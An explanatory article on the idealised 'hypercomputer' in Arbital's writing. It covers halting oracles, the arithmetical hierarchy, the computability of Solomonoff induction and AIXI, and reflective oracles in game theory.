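# The hypercomputer in Arbital's writing on ideal agents

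## Computability theory behind the idea

Arbital was a reference website on which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend) from about 2015 to 2017. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev (2018) describes starting it with Yudkowsky as a better Wikipedia and never finding enough people to write for it. Yudkowsky's short entry *Hypercomputer* (2016), last edited on 17 January 2016, uses the term for any imaginary machine that answers exact questions that no finite computer can answer. The entry is now on the mirror site GreaterWrong and the forum LessWrong, whose team announced the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). Its purpose is to let people ask what would follow if such a machine existed and ran a program that no real computer could run.

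### Turing machines and the halting problem

The mathematics behind the entry starts in the mid-1930s with Alan Turing, who wanted the simplest machine that could do any calculation a person can do by following rules. Copeland and Proudfoot (2000), in *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, describe the person Turing had in mind as a mathematician with perfect concentration and unlimited time, energy, paper and pencils, who works strictly by a rule-of-thumb method.

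A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that sits on one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. Its current state and the symbol under the scanner determine which rule applies, and the rule specifies what to write on the square, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it enters a special halting state. Every program in an ordinary programming language translates into such a table, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable from here on. Because a table of rules is a finite piece of text, a program can take another program, or itself, as input.

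Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is such a sum) is false. The halting problem is to find a single program that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, in finite time, whether that program stops on that input.

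No such program exists. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that there is one, and call it H. Given the text of a program p and an input x, H always stops with the answer "halts" or "runs forever", and the answer is always right.
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program p, D first runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
3. D then does the opposite. If H's answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
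4. D is a program, so it has a text. Run D on that text.
5. If H's answer about this run is "halts", D loops forever and H was wrong. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops and H was wrong again.

The proof rules out a single method that covers every case. Each candidate for H fails on some program and input, and different candidates can fail on different ones. The proof does not produce a program whose behaviour nobody could ever know. For any single program and input, either a trivial predictor that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "runs forever" is right.

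The argument does not depend on memory or speed, because a Turing machine already has unlimited tape and time. A bigger or faster ordinary computer would not help.

### Turing's oracle

Turing returned to the subject in his Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), published in 1939. In a short section, he supposes that we have "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems", a kind of oracle. He says nothing about the nature of this oracle except that it "cannot be a machine".

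An oracle machine follows a table of rules like any other Turing machine, except in one special state. When the machine enters that state, the oracle answers the question on the tape by sending the machine into one of two other states, one for yes and one for no. Every other step is ordinary mechanical work, and the machine still has a finite table of rules that one can write down and number.

Modern accounts usually start with an oracle for the halting problem, a level-1 halting oracle in the terms of Arbital's entry. A program with this oracle could settle Goldbach's conjecture by checking whether the search described above ever stops. Turing supposed a stronger oracle, which decides statements of the form "for each x there is a y such that ...", where a program can check the condition that fills the gap. He showed that this oracle could settle Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis,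 both unproved at the time.

The halting proof does not refute the level-1 oracle. To do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, D would have to consult it, and D would then no longer be an ordinary program. The level-1 oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, so it makes no prediction about D that D could contradict.

The same contradiction shows that no program with access to the level-1 oracle can decide halting for every program with that access. Suppose some program H₁ could. Then we could write a program D₁ that takes a program's text, uses H₁ to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text, and does the opposite. D₁ consults the oracle only through H₁, so it is one of the programs H₁ is supposed to cover. But when D₁ is run on its own text, H₁ is wrong whichever answer it gives.

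In his own version, Turing asked which oracle machines print 0s and 1s forever, rather than which ones halt. Suppose an oracle machine could recognise them. Another oracle machine could then list them and print the sequence 1 − φ_n(n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where φ_n(m) is the m-th figure printed by the n-th machine on the list. This new machine prints forever, so it is itself on the list, at some position K. Its K-th figure must then satisfy φ_K(K) = 1 − φ_K(K), but neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation.

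Deciding whether programs with a level-1 oracle halt requires a level-2 oracle. Programs that can consult a level-2 oracle have their own halting problem, which requires a level-3 oracle. Yudkowsky mentions only the first two levels and calls both hypercomputers, but the halting-problem proof applies at every level, so there is no highest one.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians also rank hard questions with the arithmetical hierarchy, which uses the form of the sentence instead of the machine that answers it. They begin with properties of whole numbers that a program can check in a finite time, such as "program p has stopped by step k". Then they put alternating blocks of "for all" and "there exists" in front. A sentence with n blocks is Π_n if it starts with "for all" and Σ_n if it starts with "there exists".

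A first-level example, in Π_1, is:

*For every number k, program p is still running after k steps.*

In other words, p never halts. A second-level example, in Π_2, is:

*For every input x there is a number k such that p, started on x, stops within k steps.*

This sentence means that p halts on every input. It is harder to settle than the first because checking even a single x may never finish.

A Π_n oracle answers every Π_n question. It also answers every Σ_n question, since the negation of a Σ_n sentence is a Π_n sentence and the oracle's answer can be reversed. It is exactly as powerful as a level-n halting oracle. For n = 1, this is because "program p halts" is a Σ_1 sentence, and any Σ_1 sentence "there is a number k with property R" is true exactly when a program that tests k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one with R eventually halts.

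The second level shows how the pattern continues. To find out whether p halts on every input, one can write a program that goes through the inputs in order, asks the level-1 oracle whether p halts on each, and stops at the first on which p runs forever. This program never stops if and only if p halts on every input, and a level-2 oracle decides whether it stops. Conversely, a program with a level-1 oracle halts if and only if there exists a record of a finished run such that, for every k, the programs that the oracle reported as endless are still running after k steps. The record can include the step at which each of the other programs stopped, so those need no further "for all". The claim that the program halts is therefore a Σ_2 sentence. Post's theorem gives the general result for every n.

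By this measure, Turing's original oracle, which decided statements of the form "for each x there is a y", was already a Π_2 oracle and so had the power of level 2. The entry uses the same notation to describe two agents whose oracles differ in strength.

### Questions that a program can settle only in the limit

For every program p, an ordinary program can still make a guess about whether p halts that is correct from some point on. It starts with the guess "p does not halt" and runs p one step at a time. If p ever stops, it changes its guess to "p halts", so the guess changes at most once.

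Nobody can tell when that point has come. After a billion steps the guess may still be "does not halt", either because p runs forever or because it halts later. There can be no general rule for how long to wait. If a program could calculate, for each p, a number of steps after which the guess was final, one could run p for that many steps and read off the answer. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

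In 1965, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently developed a theory of this kind of procedure as a model of learning by trial and error. A question is limit-computable if some program revises its answer only finitely many times and ends on the right one. The program need not signal that it has finished revising, and in the halting example it cannot.

A program with a level-1 oracle can answer exactly the limit-computable questions. If a program answers a question using the oracle, we can replace the oracle with the guessing procedure above and keep restarting the program with the latest guesses. The original program queries the oracle only finitely many times before it finishes, so all the guesses that matter eventually become correct, and the final answer settles too. Conversely, if a program settles a question in the limit, a second program can use a level-1 oracle to check whether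 the first will ever change its guess after step 1, after step 2 and so on. When the oracle's answer is no, the second program stops and outputs the guess at that step, which must be correct because it will never change.

Problems above that level are not limit-computable. For example, no program, even one that can keep revising its answer, eventually settles for every program p on the correct answer to whether p halts on all inputs.

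### The later field called hypercomputation

For decades oracles belonged to mathematical logic, and almost nobody asked whether one could be built until around the end of the twentieth century. In April 1999 Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot published *Alan Turing's Forgotten Ideas in Computer Science* in Scientific American, with the word "hypercomputation" in quotation marks in its subtitle. A research centre in Auckland, on its page *Hypercomputation*, credits the pair with introducing the term that year. Ord's *Hypercomputation* (2002) surveyed a range of models that compute more than a Turing machine and asked which of them physics might allow. Copeland and Proudfoot had written that such machines exist on paper, but that whether anyone can build one is "a big if".

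One proposal is to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. *Accelerating Turing Machines* (Copeland, 2002) describes a machine that completes each step in half the time of the one before, so it finishes all of them within twice the time the first step takes.

Another proposal relies on a kind of curved spacetime that some solutions of general relativity permit. In it, a computer can run forever while an observer elsewhere waits only a finite time. The computer runs p and sends a signal if p halts. If no signal has arrived by the end of that finite time, the observer knows that p never halts.

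Both schemes use the guessing procedure from the previous section and add a moment when someone can look back on the whole infinite run.

Philosophers have argued over whether a moment after infinitely many steps even makes sense. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp whose button somebody presses infinitely many times within two minutes, and argued that at the end the lamp could be neither on nor off. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1962 that the instructions fix the lamp's state only before the two minutes are up, so they are consistent with either state afterwards. Thomson later called his original argument "worthless". Copeland, who recounts this debate, concludes that nobody has found a contradiction in machines that finish infinitely many steps, though anyone who describes one still has to specify its state when it finishes.

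The logician Martin Davis, who had helped to prove Hilbert's tenth problem unsolvable, attacked the field on other grounds. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis (2006) argued that programming a hypercomputer requires something uncomputable in advance, so uncomputable outputs come only from uncomputable inputs. Suppose the n-th binary digit of a physical constant were 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it does not. A device that could measure this constant to any number of digits would solve the halting problem, but only by looking up answers that were there already. A measurement with infinitely many digits also makes no sense in any accepted physical theory.

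The objection applies most directly to machines of that sort, including neural networks whose connection weights are real numbers of infinite precision. It applies less well to the two schemes above, since neither begins with an uncomputable number. Davis made other arguments against the schemes. In an email exchange with Toby Ord, *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Davis (2004) held that Turing's model covers every device that works by the laws of physics as we now understand them, so the burden of proof lies with those who expect an exception. Davis gave the black-hole version of the spacetime scheme as an example of the "astounding" development an exception would require. Davis also argued that we could hardly assure ourselves that an alleged hypercomputer was one, because we only ever see finitely many outputs. Davis agreed with Ord that this would not stop such machines from existing,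 but thought it counted against their usefulness.

All of these arguments concern what anyone could build, or could recognise once built. Davis did not object to studying such models in the abstract and said that no reasonable person would. These arguments do not apply to Yudkowsky's entry, in which he calls the discovery of a hypercomputer in our universe "exceptionally unlikely" and considers only what would follow if there were one. Anyone who supposes a level-1 oracle deliberately assumes the answers to the halting problem to find out what else becomes computable. Turing's proof shows that the answers at level 1 do not yield the answers at level 2.

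## What counts as a hypercomputer

Yudkowsky defines a hypercomputer by the questions it can answer, without specifying how it works. It is an imaginary device needed to answer a "crisp question" that "can't be answered in the limit of arbitrarily large finite computers". The last part of this definition is misleading if taken literally.

### The definition part by part

Because the device is imaginary, how it gets its answers does not matter. A machine that finishes infinitely many steps and a box that contains the answers would both be level-1 halting oracles, provided they answer every halting question correctly.

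A question is crisp if its wording determines the right answer, whether or not anyone can find it. "Does program p halt on input x?" is crisp. "How good is this chess move?" is not crisp until someone defines goodness, for example as the result of the game if both sides play perfectly afterwards. Without such a definition, we can't say what a hypothetical machine that outputs the goodness of moves would output.

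The question also has to cover infinitely many cases. For any single program, some trivial predictor is right. Similarly, some finite table lists the right answers for all programs up to a given length, and a large enough computer could store it, but there is no general method for filling in such tables. So the definition has to concern a single program that handles every case, and Yudkowsky does write of a "general solution to the Halting Problem".

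Taken literally, the phrase about the limit would exclude the level-1 halting oracle, which is Yudkowsky's own first example of a hypercomputer. The halting problem is limit-computable, so a series of ever larger finite computers, each running p for longer than the last, answers it in the limit.

A better reading is that a question needs a hypercomputer if no program on a finite computer of any size can stop in every case with a correct answer that is known to be final. Both halting oracles that Yudkowsky mentions are hypercomputers on this reading.

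The answer to some crisp questions is a number with infinitely many digits. A finite computer cannot print all of π, but it can print as many digits as anyone asks for, and this should count as answering. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes estimable quantities from limit-computable ones. A quantity is estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance. π is estimable, so it does not need a hypercomputer. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can approximate it to "arbitrary but unknown precision", meaning that the estimates converge but nobody can tell how close they are to the true value.

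### Finite computers too large for the universe

Many programs that nobody could ever run do not need a hypercomputer. For example, a program could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play to its end and working backwards to the best move. The search is finite if a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a Turing machine could complete it, even though no computer we could build would ever finish.

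In *Unphysically large finite computer*, Yudkowsky gives a rough idea of the physical limits on computation. With clever engineering, we might get 10^100 operations out of our universe. To get 10^(10^100), we would have to outrun proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. His largest example is 9↑↑4, or 9^(9^(9^9)). 9^9 is 387,420,489. Raising 9 to that power gives a number with about 370 million digits, and 9↑↑4 is 9 raised to this larger number. A computer that could perform that many operations, with all its parts in communication, would not fit in a region the size of the observable universe. Yudkowsky doubts that even creating new universes to compute in would help, because the answer probably could not get back to us.

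For practical purposes, he treats such computers like hypercomputers. We can't build either kind, and in an argument both let people state a relation between agents exactly, without the extra detail that a small computer would require.

He still sees reason to prefer the finite machine where it is enough, because reasoning about infinite cases has mathematical pitfalls. Reducing a problem to one that a vast finite computer could certainly solve can therefore be an improvement or lead to new insights, especially when the problem refers to itself. One of the original definitions of AIXI contains a pitfall of this kind, described below.

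### Unlimited computing power and unrealistic setups

People also call an agent "unbounded" because of assumptions that have little to do with computing power. They may assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly or can simulate all of it, that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks, or that the agent and the world interact only through observations and actions. Writers on alignment call an agent that fits this last assumption "Cartesian".

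These assumptions make a setup unrealistic without making it computationally demanding. A noughts-and-crosses program contains the exact rules of its environment, and its opponent waits for each move, yet it runs on any phone. Conversely, a robot could not use a halting oracle to find out what is behind a closed door.

AIXI is a mixed case. It does not have perfect knowledge, because it has to learn what its environment is like. But the environment does not change while AIXI chooses each action, and nothing there can damage or change the program that makes the decisions. More computing power would not remove either of these assumptions.

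### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's entry names Solomonoff induction and AIXI as pieces of "conceptually illuminating code" that only a hypercomputer could run. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, predicts how a string of symbols will continue by considering every program that could have produced the string so far, giving more weight to shorter programs.

Take a universal machine U, which can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x:

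M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

Here |p| is the length of p in bits, so 2^(−|p|) is the probability that the coin flips produce p. Programs that differ only in bits that U never reads count as one. Given x, the predicted probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x).

As a toy example, suppose that U had only three programs:

- A is 2 bits long and prints 000000… forever. Its weight is 1/4.
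- B is 3 bits long and prints 010101… forever. Its weight is 1/8.
- C is 4 bits long. It prints 0101, then searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and prints a 1 if it finds one. Its weight is 1/16.

Suppose we observe 0101. This rules out A, although A had the most weight at the start. The other two give M(0101) = 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16. Only B continues with a 0, so the probability of a 0 is (1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3.

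The probability of a 1 depends on whether C's search ever ends. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, C eventually prints its 1, and the probability is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3. If the conjecture is true, C searches forever and the probability is 0. The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 then add up to only 2/3, because C's share goes to neither symbol. If we rescaled them to add up to 1, the probability of a 0 would be 1 if the conjecture is true and 2/3 if it is false. With or without rescaling, an exact prediction requires the answer to a halting question. The real sum runs over all programs, so it involves infinitely many such questions.

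An ordinary computer can still approach M(x). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total only rises, and it converges to M(x), but nobody can calculate how much further it will rise. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimates can go down as well as up. The prediction is limit-computable, so a level-1 halting oracle is enough to calculate it to any chosen precision.

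No ordinary program can do that. If one could, another program could use it to print, at every step, the symbol with the lower probability under M. Each new symbol would at least halve the string's probability, so the probability of the first t symbols would be at most 2^(−t). But the program that prints the string has a length c, and it alone contributes 2^(−c) to the string's probability, however many symbols have been printed. These two bounds contradict each other once t is greater than c.

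Leaving out programs like C that could stop printing would keep probability from going missing, but it makes the problem harder. It requires knowing which programs print forever, which is similar to what Turing asked about his oracle machines. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some choices of U, the resulting probabilities are not even limit-computable.

Solomonoff induction requires all this computation, but it predicts extremely well. If the data come from any computable source, and a predictor that knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff induction's expected number of errors is at most E plus a term of order √E.

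### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI chooses actions by combining Solomonoff's method with the standard theory of sequential decisions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) wrote that AIXI's major drawback is that it is uncomputable.

At each step t, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe and gives those with shorter programs more weight. Call the weighted mixture ξ. Then ξ(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after the history h and the action a. The value of an action is

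Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [γ_t · r + max Q(hae, b)],

where the sum runs over all percepts e and the maximum over all next actions b. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. In words, it adds the reward it expects now to the reward it expects later, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. The discount factors γ_t have a finite sum, so rewards in the far future count for little.

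Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use another trap to prove that no program can compute these choices. If a program could, then an environment could simulate AIXI, give no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from that. Because this environment is computable, AIXI gives it some starting weight w. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own behaviour, and eventually less than w. Departing would have an expected value of at least w, so AIXI should depart. That is impossible, because whatever AIXI does is what AIXI would do.

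AIXI-tl avoids the problem by considering only programs of at most l bits and stopping each one after t steps. Whether a program would ever halt no longer matters, so a finite computer is enough, though it would still have to be enormous. With l = 1,000, enough for 125 letters of text, there are more than 10^301 programs to try, which far exceeds the 10^100 operations our universe might allow.

### Which oracle AIXI needs

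In Arbital's entry on AIXI, Yudkowsky (2015) writes that running AIXI would take a "high-level" halting oracle. Leike and Hutter worked out what level it would take. They also argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, since a model that no program can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. Their main result is that AIXI is not limit-computable, but a version that accepts any action within some small ε of the best one is.

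The difference comes from ties. Suppose AIXI has to choose between going left and going right, and a program produces better and better estimates of the two values. If the true values are 0.7 and 0.6, the estimate for left eventually stays ahead, and the program stops changing its choice. If both values are exactly 0.7, the estimates can keep overtaking each other forever. A rule such as "go left in a tie" does not help, because the program cannot distinguish a tie from a difference too small to detect yet.

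A level-1 oracle does not fully solve this. With it, one can calculate both values to any chosen precision, so any difference shows up after a finite time. But confirming a tie means checking that the values agree at *every* precision, and this additional "for all" requires one more level.

A program that accepts any action within ε of the best doesn't need to detect ties. It can keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than ε/2. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch is a real improvement of some minimum size, so the switching must stop, leaving the program with an action within ε of the best. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero over time, so the agent's expected reward still approaches the best possible.

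They also show that determining whether two actions tie can be very hard. Take a program p and an agent that knows it is in one of infinitely many worlds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but does not know which. Going right gives a reward of 1 at every step. Going left gives the same reward in world i if p halts on input i, and none otherwise. The two actions tie exactly when p halts on every input, and whether it does is a Π_2 question. The choice made by an agent that goes left in ties therefore reveals the answer. This construction uses a specially built set of worlds, not AIXI's own mixture.

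For AIXI itself, the result depends on how one defines value over an infinite future. Hutter's original definition sets a horizon, counts rewards only in histories that last until the horizon, and moves the horizon to infinity, so rewards count only if the interaction never ends. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a smaller reward, say 0.01, and the world continues forever without further reward. The original definition gives the first action a value of 0, so the agent takes the second. AIXI is affected because its mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, like C in the toy example.

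The formula for Q above is the repaired version, which counts every reward the agent receives. It treats missing probability as a chance that the interaction ends and no more reward follows. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that missing probability behaves like a chance of death, and they consider it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

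The table below gives Leike and Hutter's results. A Δ_n question can be written in both Σ_n and Π_n form. Δ_1 means computable, Δ_2 means limit-computable, and in general a level-n oracle can answer Δ_(n+1) questions. "Π_2-hard" means that the agent's choices would reveal the answer to any Π_2 question, which rules out limit-computability. "Σ_1-hard" means that the choices would reveal the answer to any Σ_1 question, including the ordinary halting problem. The hardness results hold for particular choices of U.

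| Version | Exactly best action | Within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition, infinite future | Δ_4, Π_2-hard | Δ_3, Π_2-hard |
| AIXI, original definition, fixed lifetime | Δ_3, Σ_1-hard | Δ_2, Σ_1-hard |
| AIXI, repaired definition | Δ_3, Σ_1-hard | Δ_2, Σ_1-hard |
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ_2 | Δ_1 |

The proof that AIXI is not limit-computable applies to the original definition with an infinite future, under which even an ε-optimal version is not limit-computable. Under the repaired definition, the ε-optimal version is limit-computable, but exact AIXI is only known to be Σ_1-hard, which leaves open whether it is limit-computable too. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) call the repaired definition "arguably the correct one" and report the same bounds for it.

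*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as uncomputable but open to approximation by algorithms that improve with more computing power. This is compatible with the results on ties, because an algorithm can get ever closer to the value AIXI would achieve without ever settling on the same action.

The last table sorts the main examples by the machine each one needs, using the repaired definition of AIXI unless it says otherwise.

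| Task | Machine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess | Unphysically large finite computer | The tree of possible games is finite |
| AIXI-tl | Unphysically large finite computer, for large l or t | It tries finitely many programs and stops each after t steps |
| Halting of ordinary programs | Level-1 halting oracle | No program decides every case |
| Halting of programs with a level-1 oracle | Level-2 halting oracle | The halting proof applies again one level up |
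| AIXI within ε of the best action | Level-1 halting oracle | It needs the values only to a known precision |
| Exact AIXI | A level-2 halting oracle is enough; the original definition with an infinite future may need level 3 | It has to detect exact ties |

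## Using oracles to fix what agents know about each other

Yudkowsky also uses hypercomputers to describe what one agent knows about another. In his example, agent X has a Π_n oracle and reasons in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms for sets, which are strong enough for almost all of mathematics. Agent Y has a stronger oracle, Π_(n+1), but reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, which prove much less. Y can then predict X directly, while X can prove things about Y.

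Arbital could show readers different text depending on what they had already learned. This example has a plainer version for readers who don't know the arithmetical hierarchy, in which X has a weak hypercomputer and a strong proof system, and Y has the reverse.

### Why the relation holds

Yudkowsky does not explain why X and Y are related this way, so this explanation is a reconstruction. If n = 1, X has a level-1 halting oracle and Y has a level-2 one. X is a program that searches for ZF proofs, consults its oracle and outputs an action. Y can ask its own oracle whether this program halts. If the program halts, Y can run it, using the stronger oracle to answer X's oracle questions, and see which action it outputs.

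Y can check mechanically whether a text is a valid ZF proof, so it does not need to accept the axioms of ZF to predict that X will prove a theorem, even one that PA cannot prove.

X cannot run Y, because X's oracle is too weak to answer Y's questions. But ZF can define the level-2 oracle, so X can still reason about what a program would do with one. ZF also proves that every theorem of PA is true, because it can show that the whole numbers satisfy PA's axioms and that the rules of proof never lead from truths to a falsehood.

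Suppose Y opens a valve only after finding a PA proof that the valve's control program never reaches a certain error state. X may be unable to tell whether Y will open the valve. But X can trust Y's proofs without having seen them, so it can still prove that *if* Y opens the valve, the program never reaches the error state.

PA cannot do the same for ZF. Suppose PA could prove that ZF never proves a falsehood such as 0 = 1. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so ZF would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot do this unless it is inconsistent.

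The statement that ZF is consistent, "No ZF proof ends in 0 = 1", is a Π_1 sentence, so Y could ask its oracle whether it is true. The contrast between the agents is therefore clearest if Y uses its oracle only to predict X and uses only PA for its proofs.

Yudkowsky adds that the relation between X and Y does not require impossible powers. The oracles provide an "unphysical scenario that happens to crisply encode inter-agent relations", and it is easy to prove things about that scenario. In the real world, a large server and a phone might have this relation. The server can run a copy of the phone's software to see what it will do, and the phone can check a short proof that the server's software never leaks a password.

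### Two equal agents

The method relies on giving Y a higher oracle than X, so Y can predict X but X cannot predict Y in the same way. It therefore doesn't help with two agents that are equally good at predicting each other.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of Matching Pennies to show the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. If each could predict the other perfectly, neither choice would be stable. If the first player chose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails. But the first would predict that too and choose tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads.

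In practice, each program might try to run the other to see what it does. The first would then simulate the second simulating the first, and neither would ever finish.

Giving both players a halting oracle of the same level does not help, because such an oracle cannot determine whether programs that consult it halt. If only the second player has a level-1 oracle and the first is an ordinary program, the second can predict the first and win every time, but the players are then unequal.

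AIXI has the same problem. No program can compute its choices, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains another AIXI. The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth therefore does not apply when two AIXIs interact, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025).

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in Matching Pennies is for both players to play heads with probability 0.5. But the theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world, although real players are physical objects like any other. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that could treat an opponent as an ordinary part of their environment.

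### Reflective oracles

Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The programs can also toss coins, so their output may be random. A question consists of a program M, which must halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. An oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions:

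- If P(M outputs 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M outputs 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias.

This freedom prevents a paradox. The program M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), for example, queries the oracle about whether M is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

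- If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer either way, and q = 0.5 is consistent.

So the oracle answers 1 half the time, and M outputs 1 half the time. The halting proof requires a program that is told what it will do and then does something else, but here the oracle gives M only a random answer.

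Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all such programs at once. For some finite sets of questions, one can also construct the oracle by finding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the set has n questions, and each program consults the oracle at most B times, asking only questions from the set. Then the equilibrium strategies of a game with n(2B + 1) players give the oracle's probabilities. For the program M above, n = 1 and B = 1, so three players are enough.

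### How agents with the oracle play

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u(0) and u(1) be the payoffs of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent takes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

If the payoffs are uncertain, E samples them from the agent's model of the world, which may contain other agents. E outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. So the agent asks the oracle about (E, 0.5) and takes the answer as its action. Because the agent never runs E, it avoids the endless simulation.

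In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let the players choose heads with probabilities s₁ and s₂. The first player wants to match, so heads is worth s₂ and tails is worth 1 − s₂. Its program E outputs 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2, which equals s₂. The same calculation gives 1 − s₁ for the second player.

If s₂ were above 0.5, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, so s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below 0.5, the first player would always choose tails and the second always heads, so s₂ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s₂ = 0.5. By the same reasoning, s₁ = 0.5. The randomness in the players' actions comes from the oracle, not from a coin toss in either player's program.

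Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and actions, provided all the agents consult the same oracle. The researchers also assume that each agent maximises its expected payoff, counting only what its action would cause, and that the world's program always halts.

The assumption that the agents share an oracle is important because the oracle in effect settles in advance which equilibrium they play. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. If two drivers have to pick a side of the road, for example, one oracle makes both drive on the left and another makes both drive on the right.

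Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016, so a level-1 halting oracle is enough to calculate the probabilities of such an oracle's answers to any chosen precision. This is possible because a reflective oracle has an easier task than a halting oracle. It may randomise at the exact threshold, and in the later version of the definition it may give any answer about programs that never halt.

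If a program that would output 1 on halting runs forever, the later definition lets the oracle treat it as if it output 1 with any probability. An answer of 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the program halts. Because of this freedom, some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

### The grain of truth problem

The agents above play an equilibrium from the start. It is harder to explain how players who don't know each other's strategies could *learn* to play one. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that they can in an infinitely repeated game if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that those beliefs give nonzero probability to how the other players actually behave.

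The condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player believes that the others follow some strategy from a set S, and works out the best response to that belief. That response may lie outside S. Adding it to S changes the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again lie outside S. Meeting the condition requires a set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the others follow.

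Small sets of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such set contains the strategies that cooperate up to some round t, or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. But a player who considers only these strategies possible could not learn to predict an opponent who, say, cooperates every other round.

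*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, solves the problem for the set of all strategies that a program with a given reflective oracle can carry out. This very large set contains every computable strategy. It also contains best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it, since a program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action and then ask the oracle which is better. The oracle answers even when actions are exactly tied.

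The paper has two main results about learning, and they need different assumptions.

In the first, the players know their own payoffs in a computable repeated game and see each other's moves. Each player assigns nonzero probability to every strategy in the set and plays a best response to its beliefs. For any ε > 0, play then eventually comes within ε of an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by switching strategies. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time.

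In the second result, the players don't know the game and may not even know that other players exist. Best responses are no longer enough, because a player may believe that exploring is too dangerous and so never learn that this belief is wrong. The players instead use Thompson sampling. Each picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that a player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. These strategies can be limit-computable.

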